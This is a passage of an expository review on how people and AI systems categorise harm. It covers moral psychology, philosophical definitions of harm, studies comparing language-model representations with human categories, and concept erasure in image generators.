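People judged an act less severely when either the intent to harm or the harm itself was missing, but they still did not consider it innocent. They also judged a failed attempt to harm someone more severely than an accident that did harm someone. If they had been asked how harmful each act was, they might have ranked the two differently, since an accident can do great harm and still be forgivable.

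Schein and Gray recognize this ambiguity, noting that people call car accidents, falls and natural disasters harmful. They exclude such events from their definition, so their theory is about harm that people blame someone for. A developer usually wants to prevent harm of the other kind too. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine, someone may be injured even though nobody intended it. A named target that captured the template perfectly would cover threats and assaults but not this kind of error.

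Self-harm also fits the template poorly, because the agent and the victim are the same person. *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts* cites earlier research in which people saw actions as less harmful when the person acting was also the one affected. Yet signs of self-harm raised harm ratings in *PluriHarms*, possibly because the raters imagined an assistant answering the request and so had a second party to hold responsible.

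### Objections to the template

The main dispute over the theory concerns acts that people condemn although nobody seems to get hurt. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues gave people stories written so that no damage followed, such as one about secret, loving, consensual incest. People still called the act wrong and often couldn't explain why. If the act did no damage, something other than harm led them to condemn it.

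Schein and Gray reply that the participants never accepted that the incest was harmless. In a 1993 study of adults in Philadelphia and Brazil, 59% identified someone the incest had harmed. In later research by Edward Royzman and colleagues, people refused to believe that such an act would have no bad consequences, even after interviewers argued with them.

This is a convincing defence against these particular stories. It also makes the theory harder to test, because Schein and Gray hold that seeing harm in an act leads people to judge it immoral, and that judging it immoral also leads them to see harm in it. Someone who already condemns incest will then tend to name a victim, whether or not thoughts of a victim led to the condemnation, so asking people who was hurt can't settle which came first.

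People seem able to tell harm from other kinds of wrong. In *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, participants rated typical violations of harm norms as more harmful (5.09 against 4.14) and typical violations of purity norms as more impure (5.70 against 4.19). They saw some harm in both, as Schein and Gray would expect, but the two scales did not measure the same thing.

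McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, object to the template itself. They say it amounts to searching for the essence of immorality, a set of conditions that every immoral act must meet, although researchers who study categories have largely given up on such conditions. McHugh and colleagues think people learn to sort acts into right and wrong through practice, much as a frequent traveller learns what belongs in a suitcase. The sorting depends on the situation and on people's goals, so moral categories don't even have stable best examples. For instance, people can call the same deaths a "massacre of innocent civilians" in one conversation and "collateral damage" in another.

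The charge of essentialism is only partly fair. Schein and Gray describe a fuzzy template and a statistical relationship, and they allow for exceptions, though they also say that an act typically needs some perceived harm to count as immoral. The point about context is stronger, because people must decide who the agent and the victim are before they can apply the template. In Schein and Gray's example, one turkey farmer keeps birds in tiny cages and considers only the economics, while another sees the birds as having rich mental lives and abhors hurting them. The two could share the same template and still disagree about the cages.

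Judgments of extreme cases look steadier than this objection suggests. The clear cases in *PluriHarms* received average ratings of 92 and 7 from people of varied ages, politics and religions. McHugh and colleagues can explain this too, since they expect frequent practice to make some judgments nearly automatic. Both theories therefore predict firm agreement about murder, but they differ over whether it comes from a shared template or shared habits. That difference may not matter much to a developer choosing what to suppress.

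### How the boundary moves

What people count as harm also changes over time. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* gives the example of smoking, which people long treated as a personal choice and came to condemn morally only once they learned that second-hand smoke harms children. Perceptions of harm can compete, as they do with obesity. Some people say that being overweight causes widespread suffering, while others say that the real harm comes from stigma.

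In *Concept creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam described a broader trend: psychologists' concepts of harm, he argued, had expanded over several decades. His examples were abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. A concept could expand to include milder cases, which he called vertical creep, or new kinds of case, which he called horizontal creep. Bullying, for instance, once meant repeated aggression by stronger schoolchildren against weaker ones. Researchers later applied the word to adults at work and to messages online, and some stopped requiring repetition.

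*Moralization and Harmification* attributes this kind of growth to a feedback loop. When people see an act as harmful, they judge it immoral, and judging it immoral leads them to notice more harm. That could explain why a concept keeps growing, but not why it starts growing when it does.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested a simpler explanation, that people widen a concept when its clear examples become rare. In their first study, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For half the students, blue and purple dots stayed equally common. For the rest, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% in the first 200 trials to 6% from trial 351 onwards. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.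 The other group's answers hardly changed.

Telling people in advance that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent the shift. Asking them to be consistent did not prevent it either, even when the researchers also offered $10 to each of the five most consistent participants. The group with the offer seems to have shifted less, however. A sudden drop in blue dots had the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common instead, people narrowed the concept.

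Levari and colleagues then tested judgments closer to harm. They showed 48 students 800 computer-generated faces and asked whether each person was a threat. When the share of threatening faces fell from 50% to 6%, the students began to call milder faces threatening. In the final study, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For half of the students, clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, and these students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give participants a plant that causes itching, tell them it was a remedy for itching, and record their reactions.

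The change mainly affected the middle of each range, and people still judged very blue dots to be blue. Something similar could happen to a moderation team if its filters removed most of the extreme material from its queue. Reviewers might start to reject posts that they would have approved a year earlier, and a developer who pooled the labels from both years would be mixing labels based on two different boundaries. A written policy might not prevent this, since warnings and instructions helped little with the dots.

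The effect has limits. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) reviews research that found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which suggests that social expectations play a part. The paper also reports that the effect shrinks or disappears if the category gains more extreme examples as it becomes rarer. People seem to judge each item partly by where it falls in the range they have recently seen. If so, a team might keep its reviewers' standards steady by regularly mixing severe cases into the queue, though nobody appears to have tested this on moderators.

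Rarity usually has the opposite effect in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. People miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare, because they become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021). When harmful content is rare, a content reviewer could become more or less willing to flag ambiguous items, probably depending on details of the job, such as whether anyone points out mistakes.

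Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network to sort numbers into two categories, and made one category rare halfway through the training data. On a similarly unbalanced test set, the network found only 61% of the rare category, although 99% of the items it labelled as rare were correct. It had narrowed the category, whereas Levari's students had widened it. Unlike the students, the network had learned from correct answers, and labelling nearly everything as common produces few errors when one category is rare. As harmful content becomes less frequent, a classifier could therefore apply the category more narrowly while the people who label its data apply it more broadly.

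Levari's result explains only part of what Haslam described. The effect appeared within a single session and may not last beyond it. It is also a shift along a single scale, from blue to purple or from threatening to harmless, which resembles vertical creep. Extending "bullying" from the playground to the office applies the word to a new kind of case, and a decline in playground bullying wouldn't obviously cause that.

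### Attempts at an exact definition

If people's intuitions about harm are blurred and changeable, a developer might prefer to rely on a definition. The leading candidate in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an event harms you if you would have been better off without it. In symbols,

harm of an event = your well-being if it had not happened − your well-being given that it did.

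If the result is positive, the event harmed you, and its size is the amount of harm. For example, if a fall leaves someone with a year worth 60 units of well-being instead of 70, the fall did 10 units of harm. The account doesn't require a wrongdoer, so it covers accidents and earthquakes. It also treats harm as objective and a matter of degree. But it requires a way to measure well-being, which philosophers also dispute.

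The account fails in cases of pre-emption, where one cause acts before another that would have done the same damage. Ann shoots Victor dead at noon. Ben is standing beside her and would have shot Victor a moment later if she hadn't. If neither had been there, Victor would have lived another 40 years.

| | Ben is ready to shoot | Ben is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Ann shoots | 0 more years (what happened) | 0 more years |
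| Ann doesn't shoot | 0 more years | 40 more years |

On this account, the harm done by Ann's shot is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if she hadn't shot but Ben had still been ready to. Victor has no more years in either case, so the harm is 0 − 0 = 0. By this definition, Ann killed Victor without harming him. Counting the extra moment he would have lived before Ben fired doesn't help much, since losing a moment of life is far too small a harm for a murder.

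The same problem can arise for an AI system. Suppose a chatbot gives someone instructions for a fraud, and the person would otherwise have found identical instructions on a website and carried out the same fraud. The victim loses the same money either way, so under this account the chatbot's answer did no harm. Some people would accept that conclusion, but a rule that permitted every answer available elsewhere would be very different from what most people mean by avoiding harm.

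Ben Bradley used such cases in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) to argue that moral philosophers should abandon the concept of harm. He argued that the counterfactual account also counts too much as harm. In one example, Batman buys golf clubs as a present for Robin, then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, although most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him.

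The alternatives also have problems. On one of them, harming people means causing them to be in a bad state, such as pain or disability, whatever would have happened otherwise. This gives the right result for the golf clubs, since Robin isn't in a bad state without them. But it's hard to explain on this view why a painless death is a harm, because a dead person may not be in any state at all. It's also hard to explain why a brilliant pianist is harmed when she loses her gift but keeps ordinary abilities. She surely is, yet having ordinary abilities isn't a bad state.

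Bradley says a theory of harm should, among other things, fit our judgments about cases and explain why harm matters. He argues that no existing account meets all his requirements, and that philosophers would do better to use clearer notions, such as what makes a person's life go worse.

Neil Feit's *Plural Harm* (2015) defends a version of the counterfactual account in which several events can harm someone together even when none of them does so individually. If Ann had not fired and Ben had not been ready, Victor would have lived 40 more years, so the two events together did 40 years' worth of harm. This version therefore includes the harm that the simple definition missed. But it treats Ann's shot and Ben's readiness the same way, although only Ann fired. A defender can answer that the theory is meant to measure harm and that blame needs a separate theory, but then it doesn't capture the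 ordinary sense in which Ann harmed Victor and Ben didn't.

Feit's reply seems to show that the counterfactual approach can handle pre-emption, but not to give a developer an exact rule. Bradley's conclusion is also stronger than a developer needs. People sort furniture well enough for most purposes without a definition that has no counterexamples, and a moderation policy can be useful without one too.

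### One category or several

The researchers chose to have people rate everything from a weather question to child trafficking on one scale. People can do this, but it doesn't show that harm is a single graded category. They could also rate houses, diamonds and holidays by how expensive they are, and that wouldn't make them one kind of thing.

The philosophical and psychological accounts agree on some cases and part on others, as the table shows.

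| Case | Is anyone worse off than they would have been? | Does someone intentionally damage another person? |
|---|---|---|
| An assault | Yes | Yes |
| An earthquake injures someone | Yes | No |
| A chatbot gives a wrong dose, and a patient falls ill | Yes | No |
| A person injures themselves | Yes | No |
| A shot misses, and the target never knows | No | No, though someone tries to |
| Ann shoots Victor before Ben can | No | Yes |

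People can reasonably call any of these harmful, except perhaps the missed shot, which they would more likely call wrong or dangerous. The answers differ because "harm" covers at least two ideas, damage to someone's life and wrongdoing against them. These usually occur together, as they do in an assault.

*SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) divides harmful effects into physical, psychological, social, property, liberty, collective and ecological harm. The list comes from philosophers' theories of basic goods, not from findings about how people think. However, *PluriHarms* included these seven effects among its tags, and its raters did not treat every kind of harm alike. Direct dangers raised their ratings, while psychological and social harm were associated with lower ones.

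On this evidence, the word "harm" probably covers several overlapping graded categories, linked by family resemblance. Deliberate, serious injury to a vulnerable person belongs to nearly all of them, which would explain why people agree so well about the worst cases. Less central cases belong to fewer of them. Pollution, humiliation and a mistaken dose of medicine can be equally serious, but they have little in common beyond making someone's life go worse.

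The evidence is not conclusive, because a single broad prototype that gives more weight to physical danger than to humiliation could produce much the same ratings. To test whether harm is one category or several, researchers could ask people how good an example each case is of particular harms, such as psychological or financial harm, and check whether one ranking predicts all the others. If harm is several categories, a severe case of humiliation should be a central example of psychological harm even if people rate it as a marginal example of harm in general. A developer who chose a target by its fit to "harm" could then miss such a case even if the target matched the word well.

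## Do language models share people's categories?

Naming a harmful category to a model works only if the model has learned a category close to the one people use. Researchers debated whether AI systems would learn such categories long before they could test the question on modern language models.

### Too many possible boundaries

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognize happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and then making the machines value people's happiness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would read expressions better than any person and wouldn't make such an obvious mistake. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that the mistake looks obvious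 only because people already know which category they want.

Suppose that images differ only in whether they show blood, a weapon, a fight or a frightened face. There are 2^4 = 16 possible combinations. A category can include or leave out each combination, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible categories. If a developer labels ten of the combinations, 2^6 = 64 categories still fit every label, and they differ in which of the other six combinations they include. Yudkowsky's own example is a black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side, which has 65,536 pixels. There are 2^65,536 possible images of this kind, and 2^(2^65,536) possible categories.

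Any collection of examples fits more than one boundary, so a learner has to prefer some of those boundaries to others. Researchers call this preference the learner's inductive bias, and it may not match what the user has in mind. Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story that may never have happened. In the story, researchers trained a neural network on 100 photographs of woodland, half of them with camouflaged tanks. The network then sorted 100 new photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance when the army tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

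Yudkowsky thinks the problem is worse for what he calls unnatural categories, whose boundaries depend on what people value. People don't count the molecular smiley face as a smile because they don't want a galaxy full of them, but someone sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa, which is only paint, is smiling. In a related essay he compares two poisons. One destroys a kidney, and the other destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. People call only the second one fatal because they care more about brains than about kidneys.

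New technology also produces cases that nobody has had to judge before. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whom doctors kept alive artificially. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case would not have affected how anyone labelled the pictures.

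The counting argument is weaker than it seems, because it applies to people as well. A child who learns the word "dog" from a few dogs faces the same enormous number of possible boundaries, and still ends up with roughly the one adults use. The important question is whether a model's inductive bias resembles a person's, which can't be answered by counting possible boundaries. This reply is less effective against the point about values, since people may draw the boundaries of value concepts with the help of motives that a machine lacks.

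### Reasons to expect agreement

Kaj Sotala, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also worked, was more hopeful. In the abstract of his 2015 paper, which appears in MIRI's *New paper*, he accepts that concepts such as well-being and rights are fuzzy and that nobody can define them formally. But he cites evidence that the brain generates its concepts using a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms. An AI system that used similar ones might learn similar concepts without anyone having to define them.

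Sotala (2015), in *Concept Safety*, also considered the stronger possibility that, for a given task and kind of data, there is one best way to organize the data, which any good learner will tend to find. In the discussion that followed, he said this would lead to shared concepts only if the same organization is best for brain cells and computers, and if the human brain has come close to it. He doubted that the first condition was literally true and thought the second depended on the subject, because people combine sight and touch in nearly the statistically ideal way but have had little time to evolve good ways of organizing abstract mathematics. One commenter offered vision as evidence for Sotala's idea, since the brain's visual cortex and image-recognition programs both learn to start with the same kind of simple filter.

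Sotala's abstract also lists the strongest objections to his view, which are that human thought depends on having a body, carries leftovers from evolution, and develops through contact with other people. Language models learn from what people write to each other, so the social obstacle may be smaller for them than Sotala expected. The lack of a body could still matter for a category such as harm, which people understand partly by having been hurt.

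John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, proposed a reason why very different learners should form similar concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world allows many compact summaries, which keep only the information about a thing that matters far away from it. In a box of gas, for example, the exact positions of the molecules soon make no difference to anything outside the box, but the total energy and volume still do. Similarly, the positions of the cells in a tree have almost no effect on what happens across the field. Wentworth proposed that people's everyday concepts are among these summaries, and that a wide range of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones because tracking every detail would take too many resources.

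Wentworth's main evidence in *Alignment By Default* (2020) is that many neural networks, with different designs and training data, have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees, although nobody designed it. He estimated about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would also develop a simple internal representation of human values.

The hypothesis is more convincing for trees than for values. People in different cultures disagree about what is just, even though their brains are almost identical, so the facts about the world don't seem to lead everyone to the same concept of justice. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis. Yudkowsky gave a milder answer. He expected AI systems to share concepts used simply to predict the natural world, such as electrons, and to differ more on concepts whose boundaries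 depend on the thinker's own makeup, such as human values. Wentworth later replied that an AI system might still learn the human version of such a concept to predict people, but use it very differently than people do.

Most research on the hypothesis so far is theoretical. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review, formalizes the proofs of several theorems but criticizes the programme's progress and its relevance to making AI safe.

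Yudkowsky's milder position and Wentworth's both imply that models should share people's plain descriptive categories, such as furniture and birds. Psychologists' lists of furniture and birds can therefore test only a point on which the two largely agree. If models failed these tests, Wentworth's hypothesis would be in serious doubt, but passing them wouldn't show that models also share people's category of harm.

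### Comparing embeddings with people's judgments

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitized data collected in the 1970s by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared the human data with the embeddings of more than 40 models. They left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because they needed access to each model's internal numbers.

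Their first test concerned category boundaries. A standard algorithm grouped the items into clusters with similar embeddings, without seeing any category names, and the researchers compared the clusters with people's categories. Their measure, adjusted mutual information, is

(shared information − shared information expected by chance) ÷ (maximum possible − shared information expected by chance).

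Shared information measures how much knowing an item's cluster reduces uncertainty about its category. The score corrects this for chance, so 1 means that the clusters and categories are identical, and 0 means that they match no better than chance. For example, four fruits and four vehicles might be split into one cluster of three fruits and a vehicle and another of three vehicles and a fruit. If an item's cluster is unknown, it is equally likely to be a fruit or a vehicle, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the cluster reduces this to 0.811 bits, so the shared information is 0.189 bits. Random groups of four would average 0.115 bits. The score is therefore (0.189 − 0.115) ÷ (1 − 0.115), or about 0.08, even though six of the eight items are in the right cluster.

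The average score across models was 0.55 when Shani and colleagues used the activations from whichever layer matched people best. Picking the layer by its score inflates the average somewhat. With static embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model looks up for words before it processes any context, the average was about 0.45. Both figures indicate fair agreement, but they aren't the percentage of items that a model got right. Size mattered less than design, since BERT-large, an older model with 340 million adjustable numbers, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

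For the second test, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item and its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird", and checked whether this put the items in the same order as people's typicality ratings. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For most models, the correlation was below 0.2.

To see how low that is, suppose people rank five weapons from most to least typical as gun, sword, bomb, poison and screwdriver. A model that ranked them sword, screwdriver, gun, bomb and poison would have a correlation of 0.2 with people's ranking.

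The figures below 0.2 come from static embeddings, but the later layers did no better at tracking typicality. The layers that separated the categories best did even worse.

This test closely resembles one way developers name a category. If the target is the embedding of "weapon", and that embedding is about as close to "screwdriver" as to "gun", a cut-off on similarity will miss some weapons and include some things that aren't weapons. The result is somewhat better for image generators than for chatbots, because CLIP's text encoders, which many image generators use, did better than the models that write text. BERT also did better than those models, but its correlation was still only 0.38.

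An earlier paper, *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021), also reported weak agreement between models and people. It suggested that text misrepresents how common things are because people mention atypical items disproportionately often. For example, writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

Shani and colleagues also draw a broader conclusion, that models compress information efficiently while people keep richer, less tidy categories. The evidence for this is weaker, because their measure of efficiency gives better scores to clusters whose members lie close together in the model's own embedding space. The clustering algorithm is designed to produce such clusters, so people's categories were always likely to score worse.

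### Asking for a rating

Researchers can also ask a model directly how typical something is. In *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4*, Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 1,000 book descriptions for each of two genres and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how typical each book was of the genre. About ten people had rated each description. They also had GPT-4 rate how typical 900 tweets by members of the US Congress were of each party. The table shows how well a single answer from GPT-4 correlated with the average human rating.

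| Category | All texts | Only texts from that genre or party |
|---|---|---|
| Mystery novels | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Romance novels | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Democratic tweets | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Republican tweets | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The second column is the better test of typicality because it leaves out easy comparisons, such as a mystery novel with a cookbook. Its correlations are lower but still far above those Shani and colleagues found.

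GPT-4's ratings also matched a person's ratings more closely than another person's ratings did. This makes sense because individual raters are inconsistent and GPT-4's answers resembled an average. Its answers hardly varied when the researchers repeated the question. A developer could use such a model to estimate the typical opinion about a borderline case, but the rating wouldn't show how much people disagree.

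*Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (Gupta, Haarer and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test in five languages with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model. The study compared the model's typicality ratings for items in categories such as fruits and sports with how readily native speakers had named each item when listing members of the category. The average correlation was 0.74 for French, 0.69 for English, 0.46 for German, 0.44 for Spanish and 0.17 for Portuguese. The Portuguese data came from children, which probably partly explains the low correlation.

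People's own rankings also differed between languages, so there is no single human standard to compare a model with. The correlations between pairs of languages ranged from 0.25 to 0.71, and English and French speakers agreed most. GPT-4o-mini thus agreed with English speakers about as well as French speakers did, although the comparison between languages used far fewer items. Agreement also varied by category. People in different countries had similar ideas about typical sports but very different ideas about typical vegetables.

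### Why asking and measuring disagree

A word's static embedding is the same in every sentence, so "bat" has the same numbers whether the sentence is about cricket or caves. The model distinguishes the two meanings in its later layers. Much of what it has learned about bats, or penguins, is also in those layers rather than in the static embeddings.

Cosine similarity also depends on every number in the embeddings, including irrelevant ones. Suppose an embedding has two numbers: the first measures how bird-like something is, and the second measures the kind of writing in which the word usually appears. "Bird" is at (3, 4), "robin" at (4, 0) and "penguin" at (3, 3). The first number correctly indicates that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. But the cosine similarity with "bird" is 0.6 for "robin" and 0.99 for "penguin", because "bird" and "penguin" tend to appear in the same kind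 of writing.

A question specifies which property the model should report, but it may also let the model repeat something it has read. GPT-4o-mini has probably seen accounts of Rosch's experiments, and Gupta and colleagues explained in their prompt that people recognize a robin as a bird faster than they do a penguin. Copying can't explain the results for the tweets, though, because members of Congress wrote them in 2023, after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021.

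Researchers can find closer agreement with people's categories inside a model if they choose the right activations to examine. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B, an open model, a series of descriptions paired with the words they describe. They then gave it one more description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it supply the word. With 24 examples, it produced the exact word about 89% of the time. The researchers used the activations from which the model predicted the word as its representation of the concept.

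Xu and colleagues sorted objects into categories by comparing these representations with the average for each category. The results matched people's categories 91% of the time, against 78% for an older set of word embeddings. Comparing the representations with individual examples worked about as well, so the result doesn't favour either prototypes or exemplars. The representations also predicted people's ratings on 52 scales, such as the speed of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82.

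Language models did less well at predicting which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. One model's representations predicted 52% of people's choices, compared with 33% for guessing and a ceiling of about 68% set by people's own consistency. The errors were worst when people had relied on colour or texture, which a model trained only on text encounters only through written descriptions.

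Xu and colleagues' results are compatible with the low correlations that Shani and colleagues found. A scale such as speed isn't the same as typicality, and a full description gives a model more information than a single word. The two studies also used different models, which may explain some of the difference. Together, they suggest that open models contain much more of people's categories than their word embeddings show. But Xu and colleagues caution that models don't necessarily use these representations when they write ordinary text. A developer who finds a good representation of violence under special conditions therefore can't assume that it controls the model's behavior in ordinary use.

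### What comes to mind first

Rating an example of a category, such as a penguin, is a different task from coming up with one. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested 105 models on the second task, including recent ones such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each of its 96 prompts named a category and asked for a single word, for instance "Name a tree." Parikh generally ran each prompt eight times per model.

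"Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "carrot" 92% for vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, at least 80% of the answers were the same word. When models didn't give the most common answer, they mostly gave the same second one. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. Word frequency alone doesn't explain the top answers, since "potato" is more frequent than "carrot" in ordinary text but was only 4 of 828 answers.

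For comparison, Parikh used lists that American students had written in about 2004, counting only the first item on each list. Of these students, 31% listed oak first. Across 20 categories, the most common answer averaged 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Orange was the first fruit listed by 14% of the students, but it made up only 3 of 828 model answers. The procedures differed, because the students knew they could go on to name more items, whereas the models named one item per answer. The results also pool eight answers from each model but only one from each student. When Parikh counted one vote per model, the gap remained, at 75% against 34% in the 14 categories where that comparison was possible.

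Word associations show a similar pattern. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) gave 490 cue words to models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families at several temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At every temperature, the models' responses varied less than those of 100 people. Models whose responses varied less also tended to give associations more typical of people.

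A model that always answers "oak" may well classify a palm correctly when asked about it, so these results don't show that the models have a narrower category of trees. Parikh's results from earlier stages of training support this reading. In one family of open models, the favourite answer made up 23% of the total before training on example conversations and 54% afterwards. But when Parikh compared the probabilities that the earlier version assigned to about six common answers per category, the favourite already ranked first in 68% of categories. The later training seems mainly to have made the model more likely to give the answer it already ranked first.

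The narrowness matters when a developer uses a model to supply examples. An average of the weapons a model names would probably miss poison, just as an average of people's best examples would. Asking several models wouldn't add much variety, since they tend to give the same answers. Asking for unusual examples might not help either. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian.

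### Having a category and selecting it

If a model can rate typicality as well as GPT-4 does, the developer's problem might seem nearly solved. Matthew Barnett made a related argument about human values in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He pointed out that GPT-4 could tell people which outcomes were good or bad almost as well as an average person could. Developers could therefore use its answers as a workable measure of what people value, something that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had expected to be hard to build.

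Barnett says they reply that they always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty is making a system act on them. He accepts that GPT-4's good answers don't show that it cares about anything. His argument is stronger for a narrower task such as filtering violent images, where the developer needs only a correct verdict. But it applies only when someone asks the model the question. A developer who instead uses an embedding or a direction is relying on it to pick out the same category the model would use in its answer.

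Wentworth distinguishes learning a concept from pointing to it. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the information about its trees, but a user would still have to specify which molecules made up a tree. This is easier if a network has a simple representation of trees, though the user still has to find that representation and check that it is the right one.

Labelled examples are the usual way to specify a category to a model, but they can pick out the wrong category even when the model has the right one. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 images, marking every violent one correctly but also marking 30 harmless photographs of surgery as violent. The model has a representation of violence and another of pictures that make people flinch. A classifier that used the violence representation would match 970 of the labels. If the other representation happened to cover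 exactly the violent images and the surgery photographs, a classifier that used it would match all 1,000, and training would favour it. Testing the classifier on new labels from the same reviewers would not reveal the error.

If the reviewers had made their 30 mistakes at random, nothing in the images would predict the mistakes, and violence would probably still fit the labels best. Careless mistakes are less dangerous here than consistent ones. More labels from the same reviewers won't correct a consistent mistake and may make it easier for the model to learn, so the developer needs labels from someone who doesn't share the reviewers' habits.

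Wentworth describes a narrow window in which the labels are good enough to lead the system to what people value but too noisy for it to learn how people produced them, and he says this window may not exist. Assuming the network had a simple representation of human values, he gave training on such data a 10% to 20% chance of making a system adopt those values. That estimate is for a powerful AI system meant to share human values in general. A developer with an image filter has an easier task and can correct mistakes as they appear.

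Directions can also select too much because they are correlated with one another. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found such correlations among directions for scales such as good to bad, although the directions agreed well with people's ratings of words. People's ratings have the same structure, since people tend to call soft things kind and strong things big. A developer who moves a model along one of these directions is therefore likely to change other properties too, even if the direction closely matches the human scale.

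## What happens when a named category is erased from an image generator?

Concept erasure directly tests whether a name can specify a category, because anyone can look at the images generated afterwards and see what disappeared and what survived. Two methods from 2023, ESD and UCE, are still standard baselines, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* used both in October 2026. They change the model in different ways, but each starts from the embedding of a name.

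### How a prompt guides the picture

To decide what noise to remove at each step, Stable Diffusion makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with no text, and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = no-text prediction + α × (prompt prediction − no-text prediction).

Researchers often set α to 7.5. Suppose a noise prediction had only two numbers, and the model predicted (2, 1) without text and (5, 3) for "violence". The difference is (3, 2), so the guided prediction is (2, 1) + 7.5 × (3, 2) = (24.5, 16). Removing this noise moves the picture towards whatever the model associates with the word.

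The words enter the network through its cross-attention layers. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) explains that two matrices turn each word's embedding into a key and a value. The layer compares the key with each region of the image, and the better they match, the more of the value it adds there. In "a dog beside a fire engine", the key for "dog" affects where the dog appears, and the value affects what it looks like.

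The network's other layers don't take the prompt as input, but they also shape the picture. In the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues generated two similar cars, one from a prompt containing the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. The other layers contributed to both cars.

### Training a model away from a name

ESD, as the first section described, trains a copy of the model to move away from the concept's contribution. In symbols:

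new prediction = no-text prediction − η × (concept prediction − no-text prediction).

η sets the strength. In the example above, with η at 1, the new prediction for "violence" is (2, 1) − (3, 2) = (−1, −1), which lies on the opposite side of the no-text prediction from the original. A user who asks for "violence" gets a picture guided away from violence.

The formula comes from a statement about probabilities, in which an image becomes rarer the more likely the model thinks it is to show the concept:

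new probability ∝ old probability ÷ (probability that the image shows the concept)^η.

Suppose the model assigns an image of a stabbing a 0.9 probability of showing violence, an image of surgery 0.3 and an image of a riot 0.1. With η at 1, the edit makes the stabbing 9 times rarer relative to the riot, and the surgery 3 times rarer. With η at 2, the factors are 81 and 9. As in prototype theory, images belong to the category by degree, but here the degrees come from the model. Raising η strengthens the edit but can't correct the order of those degrees, so the edit always suppresses surgery more than riots.

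The training images may narrow the target further. ESD trains on partly formed images that the model generates from the concept's name, and these probably show typical members much more often than unusual ones. *CRCE* (2025) also criticizes ESD for removing the specific target without considering which other concepts are related to it.

Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and had an image classifier check 500 pictures of each. On average, the classifier recognized the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%. It recognized the other nine in 63.2%, also down from 78.2%. Results varied widely between objects. Erasing "French horn" removed almost every French horn but cut recognition of the other objects from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing "church" removed the crosses but left the buildings, and the classifier still recognized a church in 54.2% of pictures.

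Stronger erasure removed more of the named category but also did more damage to unrelated content. When the target was "nudity", an erasure strength (η) of 1 removed 83% of the nudity that a detector had found and lowered recognition of ordinary objects by 7%. Raising η to 10 removed 92% of the nudity and lowered object recognition by 34%.

ESD affects more than the exact words it is given. After the researchers erased paraphrases such as "Famous Tower in Paris" and asked for the Eiffel Tower by name, it appeared in an average of 38 pictures out of 100, down from 79. Erasing "nudity" lowered the share of flagged images for harassment prompts from 34% to 16%, as much as erasing a list of twenty harms that included "harassment". This is possibly because many of the pictures for those prompts had contained nudity, or because the training changed the pictures in some other way so that the detectors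 no longer flagged them.

### Changing the weights with a formula

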